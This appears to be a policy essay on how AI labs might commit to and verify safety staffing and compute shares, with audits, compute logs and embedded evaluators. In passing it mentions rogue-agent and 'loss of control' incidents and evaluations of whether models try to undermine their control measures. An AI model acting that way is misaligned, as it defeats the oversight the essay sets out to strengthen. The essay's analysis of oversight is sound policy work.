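The finding that early commitment loses little applies only to fixed shares, because Gan compared them only with each other. In the baseline, a share that changes over time does 6.7 percentage points better than a fixed one, far more than 0.15. If the model is right about timing, a lab would therefore do better to promise a schedule of shares, high at first and lower later, than a single number.

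The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and that the lab has no aims of its own. It therefore can't predict whether a real lab would keep such a promise.

### What the shares would mean for staff

The table applies the proposals to the hypothetical lab with 100 units of compute, 3 of them for safety. In each range, the lower figure is for compute taken from capability research and the higher figure is for compute taken from customers. ptd's headline figure could refer to R&D compute or to all compute, so the table includes both interpretations.

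| Proposal | When it applies | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the R&D budget, measured in compute | At once | 16.7 to 23.5 units |
| ptd's 25%, as a share of R&D compute | At 205 points | 12.5 to 15.7 units |
| ptd's 25%, as a share of all compute | At 205 points | 25 units |
| Institute for Progress | After a threshold still to be set | No set amount |

None of these proposals sets a minimum headcount ratio. The Institute for Progress comes closest by proposing to move talent as well as compute, but it doesn't say how many people. The one-third proposal covers salaries as part of the budget but doesn't set a separate share for staff.

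Converting a budget share into a staffing ratio requires knowing how much compute each researcher uses. Suppose a lab spends four times as much on each capability researcher's compute as on their pay. If safety researchers have the same pay and use the same amount of compute, a third of the budget supports a third of the research staff. If they each use half as much compute, that share supports about 45% of the staff, and if they each use twice as much, about 22%.

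## Would a minimum ratio of safety staff bind a lab?

Since none of these proposals sets a minimum for staff, the following clause is an invented illustration of what a lab might promise:

> At least 20% of research staff, in FTE, work mainly on safety, averaged over each quarter.

A promise binds a lab if keeping it would sometimes make the lab do something it otherwise wouldn't. A promise to make safety staff at least 20% of research staff looks demanding. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four labs, which together had more than 11,000 employees. Those 373 would meet the minimum only if the labs had no more than about 1,900 researchers.

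### Three ways to reach 20 percent

The hypothetical lab has 2,000 employees, 800 of them research staff. If it counts alignment and evaluations as safety work, but not safeguards, it has 100 safety staff, or 12.5% of research staff.

Most people would expect the lab to meet the minimum by hiring. It would need 75 new safety researchers, not 60, because each hire also adds to the total. Moving 60 people from capability research to safety would also meet the minimum, and would slow capability research.

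Relabelling staff is quicker. The lab has 100 research staff who build safeguards, and counting 60 of them as safety staff would bring the ratio to 20% without changing anyone's job. Counting all 100 would bring it to 25%, and the lab could then move 40 of its 60 alignment researchers to capability work and still meet its 20% commitment.

The lab can also raise the ratio by shrinking its count of research staff. If it moves 300 capability researchers to a subsidiary, replaces them with contractors or calls them product engineers, it has 500 research staff left, and its 100 safety staff make up 20% of them.

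| What the lab does | Safety staff | Research staff | Ratio | People added to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 800 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Hires 75 safety researchers | 175 | 875 | 20% | 75 |
| Relabels 60 safeguards staff | 160 | 800 | 20% | 0 |
| Moves 300 capability researchers out of the total | 100 | 500 | 20% | 0 |

Even if the lab never changes a label, the wording lets it comply with less safety work than the ratio implies. "Mainly" suggests more than half of a person's time. If 160 people each spend 51% of their hours on safety and the lab counts each of them as one FTE, it complies, though they do only as much safety work as about 82 full-time people. If the lab can count only the hours they spend on safety, its ratio is about 10%.

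Averaging over a quarter is sensible, because otherwise a couple of resignations could put the lab in breach. But it also lets the lab take people off safety work at the worst time. The lab could have 196 safety staff for ten weeks and only 40 for the three weeks before a big release, and still average exactly 160 over the 13 weeks.

### What a minimum would add

A ratio is simple enough for a job applicant or a senator to understand, and unlike OpenAI's compute pledge, it requires more as the company grows. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI and his AGI readiness*, an article about the senior adviser's departure in October 2024, reports that OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 in less than a year. If OpenAI had promised only to keep the 30 or so people Kokotajlo described as AGI safety staff, their share of employees could have fallen by more than half in that time, whereas a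 fixed ratio would have required about 66 people.

New hires are also hard to fake. A lab can redefine the work of existing staff, but 75 additional people would need contracts and salaries, and their colleagues would know what they work on. The money matters less, because at an assumed $1 million a year each, they would cost $75 million, and Anthropic spent more than a hundred times that on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

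Finding the people would be harder, because 75 is about an eighth of the technical safety researchers that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted worldwide. If several labs had to hire that many at once, they would have to train newcomers or take staff from universities, non-profits and government institutes. Hiring from those organisations would raise the labs' ratios without adding anyone to the field, and could leave fewer experts to scrutinise the labs from outside.

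A minimum ratio could also protect safety work when a company reorganises or cuts its budget. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* gives a timeline of such changes. It includes the closure of two teams and the departures of Leike, of Brundage, who led work on AGI readiness, and of Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health. OpenAI has tended to reply that the work continues elsewhere in the company.

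With a minimum ratio, outsiders could test that reply. Suppose the invented lab has 160 safety staff and closes a team of 40. If all 40 stay in safety work, the ratio remains at 20%. If they move to capability research, it falls to 15% and the lab has to replace them. A figure like this would have helped in August 2026, when OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team but described only reporting lines, which don't show whether the work gained or lost people. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told the publication that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

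But the clause wouldn't protect any particular team. A lab could close a team whose findings it disliked and hire the same number of people for less awkward safety work. A lab with 25% safety staff could also cut to 20% and say it had kept its promise.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

How a lab divides its human researchers between safety and other work may also indicate how it will divide its AI researchers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both plan to rely on AI systems to help with alignment research as models become more capable. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* (2025), Michael Dickens doubts that companies will use AI for alignment research on a large enough scale.

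He points out that AI companies already employ plenty of human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to alignment. If it made sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, he reasons, it would also make sense to put most human researchers on it now. He therefore expects companies to divide AI labour as they divide human labour. Competition would also discourage them from putting most AI systems on alignment, because the leading company would be at most a few months ahead and could still say it had no time to spare.

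Dickens is skeptical that companies will change their priorities when the danger is closer, even if current systems are far from dangerous. He would find this easier to believe if the companies weren't already acting recklessly, and he thinks a company that intends to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

The argument shows that labs might not change their priorities, but it is weaker as a prediction that they won't. A company can reasonably treat a dangerous model differently from a harmless one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic moved resources to safety in 2026 as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic's figures for one week in July also only partly support Dickens. Safety got only about 12% of the compute in AI-driven research, but that was a larger share than it got in the rest of the research.

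A commenter replied that a constant share might be enough. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 5 of them on alignment, and AI multiplies its research labour by 100. Alignment then gets the equivalent of 500 researchers and everything else gets 9,500. Alignment research could still keep up with capability research if alignment is the easier problem, or if a compute shortage slows capability research more. Nobody knows whether either is true. The commenter thought that more resources for alignment would keep raising the chance of success.

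If Dickens is right about habits, a lab that gets used to having a fifth of its staff work on safety may later assign a fifth of its AI labour to safety too. The sample clause wouldn't require this, since AI agents aren't staff.

### Authority over releases

A lab could satisfy the clause in full without giving its safety staff any power. All 160 of them could advise against releasing a model, and the chief executive could still release it.

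David Robinson's experience at OpenAI shows that someone in a safety job can have little control over the pace of work. Robinson resigned around the beginning of October 2026 and explained why in an article for *The Atlantic*, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He still thought OpenAI was going from one launch to the next without enough care.

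Robinson put much of the blame on "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He said in a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. Doubling the number of people who write safety reports wouldn't change that practice. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, as it had done that summer, but the company's leaders made that decision.

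A head of safety with the power to stop a release also needs enough staff to use it well. The decision depends on test results, which a small team may not have by the launch date.

### Small teams and separate departments

Some AI safety researchers have discussed what ten worried people could achieve at a careless lab with about 1,000 researchers. With so little influence, the ten would have to choose measures that hardly inconvenienced anyone, such as reviewing records of how the lab had used its own models. An optimistic guess was that they could get 3% of the lab's compute, three times their share of the researchers. A sceptic suggested 0.3%, partly because the lab would value the ten's work less than other people's. Sceptics also doubted that many useful measures would cause so little inconvenience, since almost any change to a complicated system takes up somebody's time.

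Both figures are guesses, and even the optimistic one is an estimate of what can be done in a bad situation. Who the safety staff are can matter more than how many there are, but relying on a few well-placed people is fragile, as the Superalignment team found when it lost Sutskever's influence. A minimum would be most useful at a lab where safety staff have no influential ally.

A separate safety department may also encourage everyone else to treat safety as somebody else's job. Robinson's model of good practice is an airport, where the mechanics who carry out checks don't work in a safety department. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, other checks will catch the mistake before it causes a disaster. In his commentary on Robinson's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, makes the related argument that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture, because people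 determined to game them will always find a way.

The word "mainly" makes this worse because it excludes people who spend only a small part of their time on safety. If 400 of the invented lab's researchers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do the work of 40 full-time safety staff, but none of it counts toward the ratio. The lab could raise its ratio by moving this work to 40 specialists, even if the researchers who know the systems best then stopped looking for problems.

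Counting hours instead of job descriptions would remove that incentive. No rule would create a good culture, but outsiders can check a staffing figure more easily than a company's claim that all its employees care about safety. Anthropic made roughly that claim when it objected to Glass.ai's count.

### Missing science and missing expertise

According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wants new science to ensure that significantly more capable systems make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it before anyone builds them.

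A minimum headcount doesn't clearly help with the science. Mowshowitz quotes what Robinson said about the alignment problem on *The Ezra Klein Show*: "It's not that we haven't got the resources". Robinson thinks researchers don't know how to solve it. If so, a lab could double its alignment staff and make little progress. But new science usually comes from researchers, so the lack of a method is a weak reason to employ few of them. The more serious worry is that a lab rushing to reach 20% would hire people to run existing tests, because they are easier to find than people who might discover something new.

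Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger quoted in *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, doubts that alignment needs a scientific breakthrough. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers fix one small problem after another without a grand theory of why planes crash. On that view extra staff should help, because finding and fixing many small faults takes many people. But Decker also believes that alignment research is simply capability research. If that is true, a lab couldn't count its safety researchers separately.

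Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe, which is a narrower claim than some summaries suggest. Mowshowitz adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either, but neither man surveyed the companies' staff. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, agreed with the core of the criticism. He said that professional safety engineering wasn't well enough established in AI, and that practices that were adequate a year earlier no longer were.

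The sample clause would not encourage such hires. Aviation safety engineers who redesign a lab's launch procedures probably aren't research staff, so hiring 20 of them would leave the ratio unchanged. If the lab did classify them as research staff, they would count no more toward the ratio than 20 people who run benchmarks.

### Counting people when agents do the research

The clause covers only people, who do a shrinking share of the research at labs such as Anthropic. Suppose the invented lab has 160 safety staff among its 800 researchers and runs 8,000 AI agents that each do as much work as one person. If 160 of the agents work on safety, safety gets 320 of 8,800 units of labour, or 3.6%, while the official ratio is still 20%.

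Agents can also raise the ratio without improving safety. If they replace 300 capability researchers, the lab's original 100 safety staff make up 20% of the 500 people who remain. Moving people to a subsidiary has the same effect, but with agents the lab doesn't have to hide anything, and its capability research continues as before.

A minimum share of compute would cover the agents' work, but a minimum share of staff would still have some use, because people decide what the agents should study and check what they produce. At Anthropic, people saw only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitoring system flagged, and the number of available reviewers limits how far that fraction can rise.

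### California's nurse-to-patient ratios

Hospitals have much more experience with staffing minimums. California passed a nurse staffing law in 1999, and the state's health department spent several years setting the ratios, which took effect in 2004, according to the Leonard Davis Institute (2010), a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A nurse may care for no more than two patients in intensive care, five in a medical-surgical unit or six in a psychiatric unit (California Healthline, *Study: California’s Nurse-Patient Ratios Boost Patient Outcomes*).

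The law did increase staffing. California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* describes a study that found hospitals mainly used registered nurses and filled gaps with temporary staff. Some people had feared that hospitals would instead use licensed vocational nurses, who are cheaper and less qualified, much as a lab might fill a safety quota with junior staff. Nursing care also rose by about 8% in the study's comparison hospitals, from 5.75 to 6.22 hours per patient day (adjusted), so California's hospitals would probably have added some nurses without the law.

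The best-known study of the effect on patients is *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, by Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2010). They surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2006 and combined the answers with hospital discharge records to examine how nurses' workloads were related to patient deaths, including deaths after complications. They estimated that with California's ratios, deaths among general surgery patients would have been 10.6% lower in Pennsylvania and 13.9% lower in New Jersey. HealthLeaders Media reports that this amounted to 468 lives.

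The figure of 468 is hypothetical, since neither state adopted the ratios. The survey covers a single year after the law took effect, and hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways, such as equipment or management. Aiken herself warned that the results in California might not be due to the law alone, according to DPE AFL-CIO's *Impact of Nurse-to-Patient Ratios* (2011), a fact sheet from a union organisation with an interest in omitting the warning.

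Comparing changes over time isolates a law's effect better. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* used data from 2000 to 2006 to test whether staffing and quality of care changed more in California than in states without such rules. It grouped hospitals by their earlier staffing levels, which helps because a minimum should most affect hospitals that start below it. *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules*, a study of Japanese hospitals, describes the evaluations' results for patients as mixed overall, though the law achieved its main aim of raising staffing.

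*Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a review of the research, finds an increasingly compelling case that low staffing harms patients, but concludes that nobody has settled how best to work out the right number of nurses. Some patients need more care than the minimum allows for, so a hospital can comply and still be short of staff. A lab with 20% safety staff could also have too few.

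Employers may also fail to meet a minimum. In 2018, California raised its minimum for nursing homes from 3.2 to 3.5 hours of nursing care per resident per day and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours for nurse aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared the state's homes with those in neighbouring states that hadn't changed their rules. Total staffing in California rose by 4.8% and aide staffing by 6.5%, but only about 90% of homes met the overall minimum and about 70% met the one for aides. A lab's voluntary promise deserves less confidence than a legal requirement like these.

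The effect of a minimum ratio depends on how it counts staff, as Japan's hospitals show. Before 2006, the highest standard in Japan's hospital payment rules was two patients for each nurse the hospital employed. Because nurses work in shifts, this meant about ten patients for each nurse on duty. The government then began to measure the ratio per shift and introduced a higher standard of seven patients per nurse, which led hospitals to add nursing staff. Similarly, the number of safety researchers a lab employs doesn't show how much safety work they do unless the lab also reports the hours they spend on it.

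### Why labs are harder cases than hospitals

A nurse-to-patient ratio compares staff with their workload. A hospital can improve it only by adding nurses or treating fewer patients, and either change gives each nurse less to do. Dismissing doctors or moving them to a subsidiary has no effect on the ratio. The sample clause compares safety staff with other researchers, whose number is only a rough guide to how much safety work there is. A lab with a small research staff and a very dangerous model might need far more than 20%.

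Regulators can also tell who is a registered nurse, because nurses have licences, while any lab can call an employee a safety researcher. Researchers can study nurse ratios by comparing death rates across many hospitals, but there are only a few frontier labs, and nobody can wait for a series of catastrophes to find out which ratio works. Finally, California's law applies to every acute care hospital in the state, whereas a lab that commits to a ratio on its own bears a cost its competitors avoid.

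A closer equivalent for a lab would be a limit on workload, such as a maximum number of flagged transcripts per reviewer or risky training runs per evaluation team. This would suit monitoring and testing quite well, but it wouldn't work for alignment research, because nobody knows how much work there is to do.

### Terms that would make the clause bind

To prevent relabelling, the lab would have to publish a list of the work that counts as safety and keep it with the promise. If it changed the list, it should report the ratio under both versions for at least a year. If the lab started counting safeguards staff, the published ratio under the original list would then still be 12.5%.

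The total should include researchers at subsidiaries, contractors, and anyone who has moved from research to a product job but still does the same work. The rule should also set a minimum number of safety staff as well as a percentage. If the invented lab had to keep at least 160 safety staff, it couldn't comply by moving 300 researchers elsewhere or replacing them with agents. The lab would also have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety, so that the rule covers the agents too.

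Only hours spent on safety should count, including those of people who mostly do other work. The quarterly average could stay if the lab added a weekly minimum of, say, 15%. The lab would then need the equivalent of at least 120 people working on safety in the weeks before a release, rather than the 40 the original clause would have allowed.

A minimum ratio doesn't give safety staff any authority, so the lab would have to promise that separately, for instance by committing to let its head of safety delay a release until safety tests are complete. The lab should also count safety engineers from fields such as aviation towards the minimum, but set a separate minimum for alignment researchers so that the engineers don't displace them.

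The promise also needs a consequence, since a missed target might otherwise only embarrass the lab. The lab could agree that after two quarters below the minimum, it would not start a new frontier training run until it had made up the shortfall. A year's notice before any withdrawal would stop the lab from dropping the clause just as it became burdensome, and someone outside the lab would need enough access to confirm the figures. Because trained safety researchers are scarce, the lab might reasonably start at 15% and reach 20% over two years.

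Under these terms, the invented lab could reach 20% only by hiring more people for safety work or giving its existing researchers more time for it.

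## How a staffing share could be verified

Even under those terms, only the lab would know whether it had kept its promise. To confirm a figure of 20%, an outsider would have to count the safety staff and the research staff, and find out what work the safety staff do. Public information helps a little with counting the safety staff, but the rest requires cooperation from the lab or from people who work there.

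### Public traces

Job profiles, author lists and vacancies are the weakest evidence, but anyone can check them without asking the lab. Glass.ai searched profiles on Olson's behalf, Finke counted publications, and Denain and Hutcheson counted vacancies. These sources don't show how much time a person spends on safety, and they miss people who leave no public record.

Outsiders could estimate how many people they are missing by comparing two of these sources, much as biologists estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish. Suppose a search of profiles finds 100 safety researchers at a lab, and the lab's safety papers list 60 authors, 40 of whom are among the 100. The search therefore found two-thirds of the authors. If it also found two-thirds of the lab's other safety researchers, the lab has about 150 in total.

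The true number is probably higher, because people who publish papers are more likely to have a public profile. The method also doesn't give the total number of researchers unless someone applies it to the whole research staff.

### Company statements

A lab can count all its staff because it knows whom it pays. Microsoft's responsible AI figures and xAI's survey answer of four full-time equivalents are the clearest examples of company-reported staff numbers. But the company chooses the definition and the date, and it can withhold the number in a year when it looks bad. Anthropic at least stated which week was covered by its estimate that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety.

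A statement is more useful when a company must repeat it on a fixed schedule, use the same definition each time, and face a penalty if it is false. No frontier lab has agreed to this for its safety staff. Social media companies have had to do something similar since 2023.

### What the EU learned from counting moderators

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a report every six months on the human resources they dedicate to content moderation for the EU, broken down by official language. The report must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. The Act sets no minimum number of moderators, but it requires an independent audit of each platform's compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

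In the first round of reports, in autumn 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. These figures suggest that X had far fewer moderators than its rivals, but the comparison is rough because X's moderators worked on posts from all over the world, while TikTok described its 6,125 as dedicated to EU content. Counts by language are also imprecise, since a moderator who reads both French and German can be counted under each, and one who reads English may spend most of the day on American posts.

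Comparing X's own reports over time worked better. In May 2024, the Commission noted that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous report and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. It then demanded more information from the company. No frontier lab has published the repeated counts of safety staff needed for such a comparison.

The Commission later introduced common templates, and platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025. The templates should make the reports easier to compare, but they came after almost two years of inconsistent reports. A rule for AI labs could include a template from the start. It would also have to require the total number of research staff so that a share could be calculated, since Article 42 only produces a count of moderators. "Safety researcher" is a much vaguer job than "content moderator", so the template would also need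 the published list of safety work that a binding promise already requires.

### The EU code of practice and SB 53

Neither of the main sets of rules for frontier AI requires labs to publish staff numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and should be appropriate for the level of risk, but the code sets no amounts. The Commission's AI Office can ask a company for more information, so a regulator might learn the size of a safety team without it being made public.

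The code treats whistleblower protection as part of a healthy "risk culture". Its examples include telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance and the use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to disclose how many people work on safety or what share of compute those people get. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer is following its framework, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

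Under these provisions, a lab could easily strengthen a staffing promise by putting the minimum ratio into its SB 53 framework, because California's attorney general could then take action over a breach or a false report. However, the lab could rewrite the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine also equals only the yearly cost that the earlier example assumed for one safety researcher, so a lab that was 75 people short would save much more than it paid in a single fine.

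SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A shortage of safety staff would seldom meet the second test by itself, but it could meet the first if the lab had put a staffing minimum into its framework. The Act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people these employees can report to.

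The public learns little from SB 53's incident reports. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the threshold for a "critical" incident is so high that OpenAI's rogue-agent incidents in 2026 didn't meet it, and companies don't have to disclose much detail about incidents that meet it.

A lawsuit can force a lab to disclose more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Lawyers in such a case can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which might well reveal staffing records. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and is meant to prove particular violations, so it can't replace regular checks.

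### Payroll records and a sample of interviews

An auditor with access to the lab's records could get a much better answer than any of these sources provide. The lab would first hand over two lists, one of everyone it counts as safety staff and one of all its research staff, for a date the auditor picks. The auditor would compare the lists with payroll, contractor agreements and organisation charts to confirm that the people exist, see whom they report to, and check whether the lab had recently moved a large number of researchers to a subsidiary.

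Payroll records can't show how people spend their time, so the auditor would also choose some of the safety staff at random and interview them in private. Suppose the invented lab lists 200 of its 800 researchers as safety staff, a ratio of 25%. The auditor interviews 40 of the 200 and finds that 12 mostly do other work. The other 28 are 70% of the sample, which suggests that about 140 of the 200 should count as safety staff. The best estimate of the true ratio is therefore 140 out of 800, or 17.5%.

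A sample of 40 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion and n is the number of interviews. Here it is about 7.2 percentage points. Because the auditor has interviewed a fifth of the group, a standard correction reduces this to 6.5 points. Doubling it gives a 95% margin of about 13 points, or 25 people, so the true number probably lies between 115 and 165. More interviews would narrow the range. The table shows by how much, assuming that 70% of those interviewed do mostly safety work at every sample size.

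| Interviews | Likely number of safety staff | Likely ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 115 to 165 | 14% to 21% |
| 80 | 124 to 156 | 15.5% to 19.5% |
| 120 | 130 to 150 | 16% to 19% |
| All 200 | 140 | 17.5% |

With 40 interviews, the auditor could be fairly confident that the lab's claim of 25% is wrong, but couldn't rule out that the lab meets a 20% minimum. Eighty interviews would be enough to rule that out. At an hour each, they would take two people about a week, which is a modest amount of work for a company with thousands of employees.

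The auditor should also interview some of the 600 researchers who aren't on the safety list. Interviews like these could test Anthropic's claim that its safety work is spread across all its key teams. If 2 out of 40 turned out to work mainly on safety, that would suggest another 30 people among the 600, which would lift the invented lab above the minimum, to 170 safety staff or just over 21%. But 2 out of 40 is very weak evidence, and the real number could be anywhere from about 4 to 100. The auditor would need a bigger sample, because the same error in the estimated share changes the total more in a group of 600 than in a group of 200.

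If the promise is measured in hours rather than people, interviewers have to ask about hours too. Suppose the 28 people spend an average of 80% of their time on safety and the other 12 spend an average of 20%. The average for all 40 is then 62%, so the 200 people on the list would be equivalent to 124 full-time staff, or 15.5% of researchers.

The margin of error covers only chance in who gets interviewed, not errors from people who misremember how they spent the month or tell the auditor what their manager would like to hear. The auditor could reduce these errors by asking for examples of recent work and checking some of them against calendars or code. Two auditors might also disagree about whether someone who trains a model on human feedback does safety work, so they should classify some of the same interviews separately and publish how often they agreed. No frontier lab appears to have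 let anyone publish an audit like this.

### Logging compute

Compute is easier to audit than people's time because computers can log what they run. Dean and Larsen's compute plan, published through the AI Futures Project in November 2026, builds on this. It was designed to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, but much of it would also help to check a safety share.

Each lab would first log all its computing jobs in a database. An entry for a research job would list the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the dates, the owner, and the code and data used. It would also link to any AI agents that the job started. Jobs that serve customers, run models for the company's own staff, or monitor other jobs would have slightly different entries.

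The lab would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and add them up. Next, AI systems and people would classify research jobs as capabilities work or other research. The lab would separately estimate how much of its compute was idle, for example because it was broken or kept as a spare.

Finally, the lab would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want each report to explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the lab had classified as something other than capabilities work, weighted toward those that use more compute, so that readers could judge whether the classification was fair.

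They suggest that labs start by including these reports in their SB 53 frameworks and move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. An executive could still lie, but they think legal risk would make chief executives and boards check their numbers much more carefully. That seems right, since few directors would want to sign an untested figure.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, when labs would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. This figure is their own estimate, and no lab has tried the system.

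If the 6% error means 6 percentage points of a lab's total compute, an auditor could easily confirm that capabilities research had fallen from 66% to 20%, as in the plan's example of a slowdown. An error that size would make a small safety share much harder to verify, because a lab that reported 4% could be using anything from nothing to 10%. The error might be smaller in ordinary times, when a lab has less to gain from cheating, but the plan gives no figure.

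A safety share would also need its own category, because the plan separates only capabilities work from other research. Compute logs would also miss a lot of what safety staff do, such as reading transcripts, arguing about a release or thinking. But the logs could still support a staff audit. Every research job has an owner, so an auditor could look up the people on the safety list and see what they run. Anyone on the list who runs almost only capabilities training would be worth interviewing.

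### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators would provide the most thorough check, since they can ask questions as they arise. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring them into Anthropic. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised them "employee-like access". The two companies have since taken quite different approaches.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with this kind of access. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would rather have evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

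Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

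Anthropic is setting up three tiers for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do a narrow investigation and need permission to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

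Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests of model alignment. Transluce is unusually open about the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce isn't taking payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused.

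None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

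OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Caution about internal messages is understandable at a company with valuable secrets. A short pilot is also a reasonable way to begin, but it is less than Altman promised.

Verifying a staffing ratio depends as much on what evaluators assess as on what they can access. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers what he considers an evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of them seems to cover staffing or the division of compute either. Anthropic is a little further along, because it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor its measurements of compute. But evaluators with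 access like a risk team's probably can't see payroll, so METR might still need a separate agreement to count staff.

Publication rules could also prevent an auditor from reporting what it learns in interviews. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. In the invented lab, the finding that 12 of 40 people mostly do other work comes entirely from such conversations. If the lab refused to confirm it, an auditor on Apollo's terms could say only that the lab had refused and that this limited the conclusions. METR had proposed better terms in October, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

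Independence is another problem, because labs choose their own evaluators and may not rehire one who annoys them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest but still leaves them dependent on the lab for repeat work. A regulator could remove that dependence by choosing the evaluator or guaranteeing a fixed term.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

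An audit also needs employees who feel safe talking to auditors. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which examined it from outside.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that this happened more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI doesn't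 fire people for raising concerns. They didn't describe the breach, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

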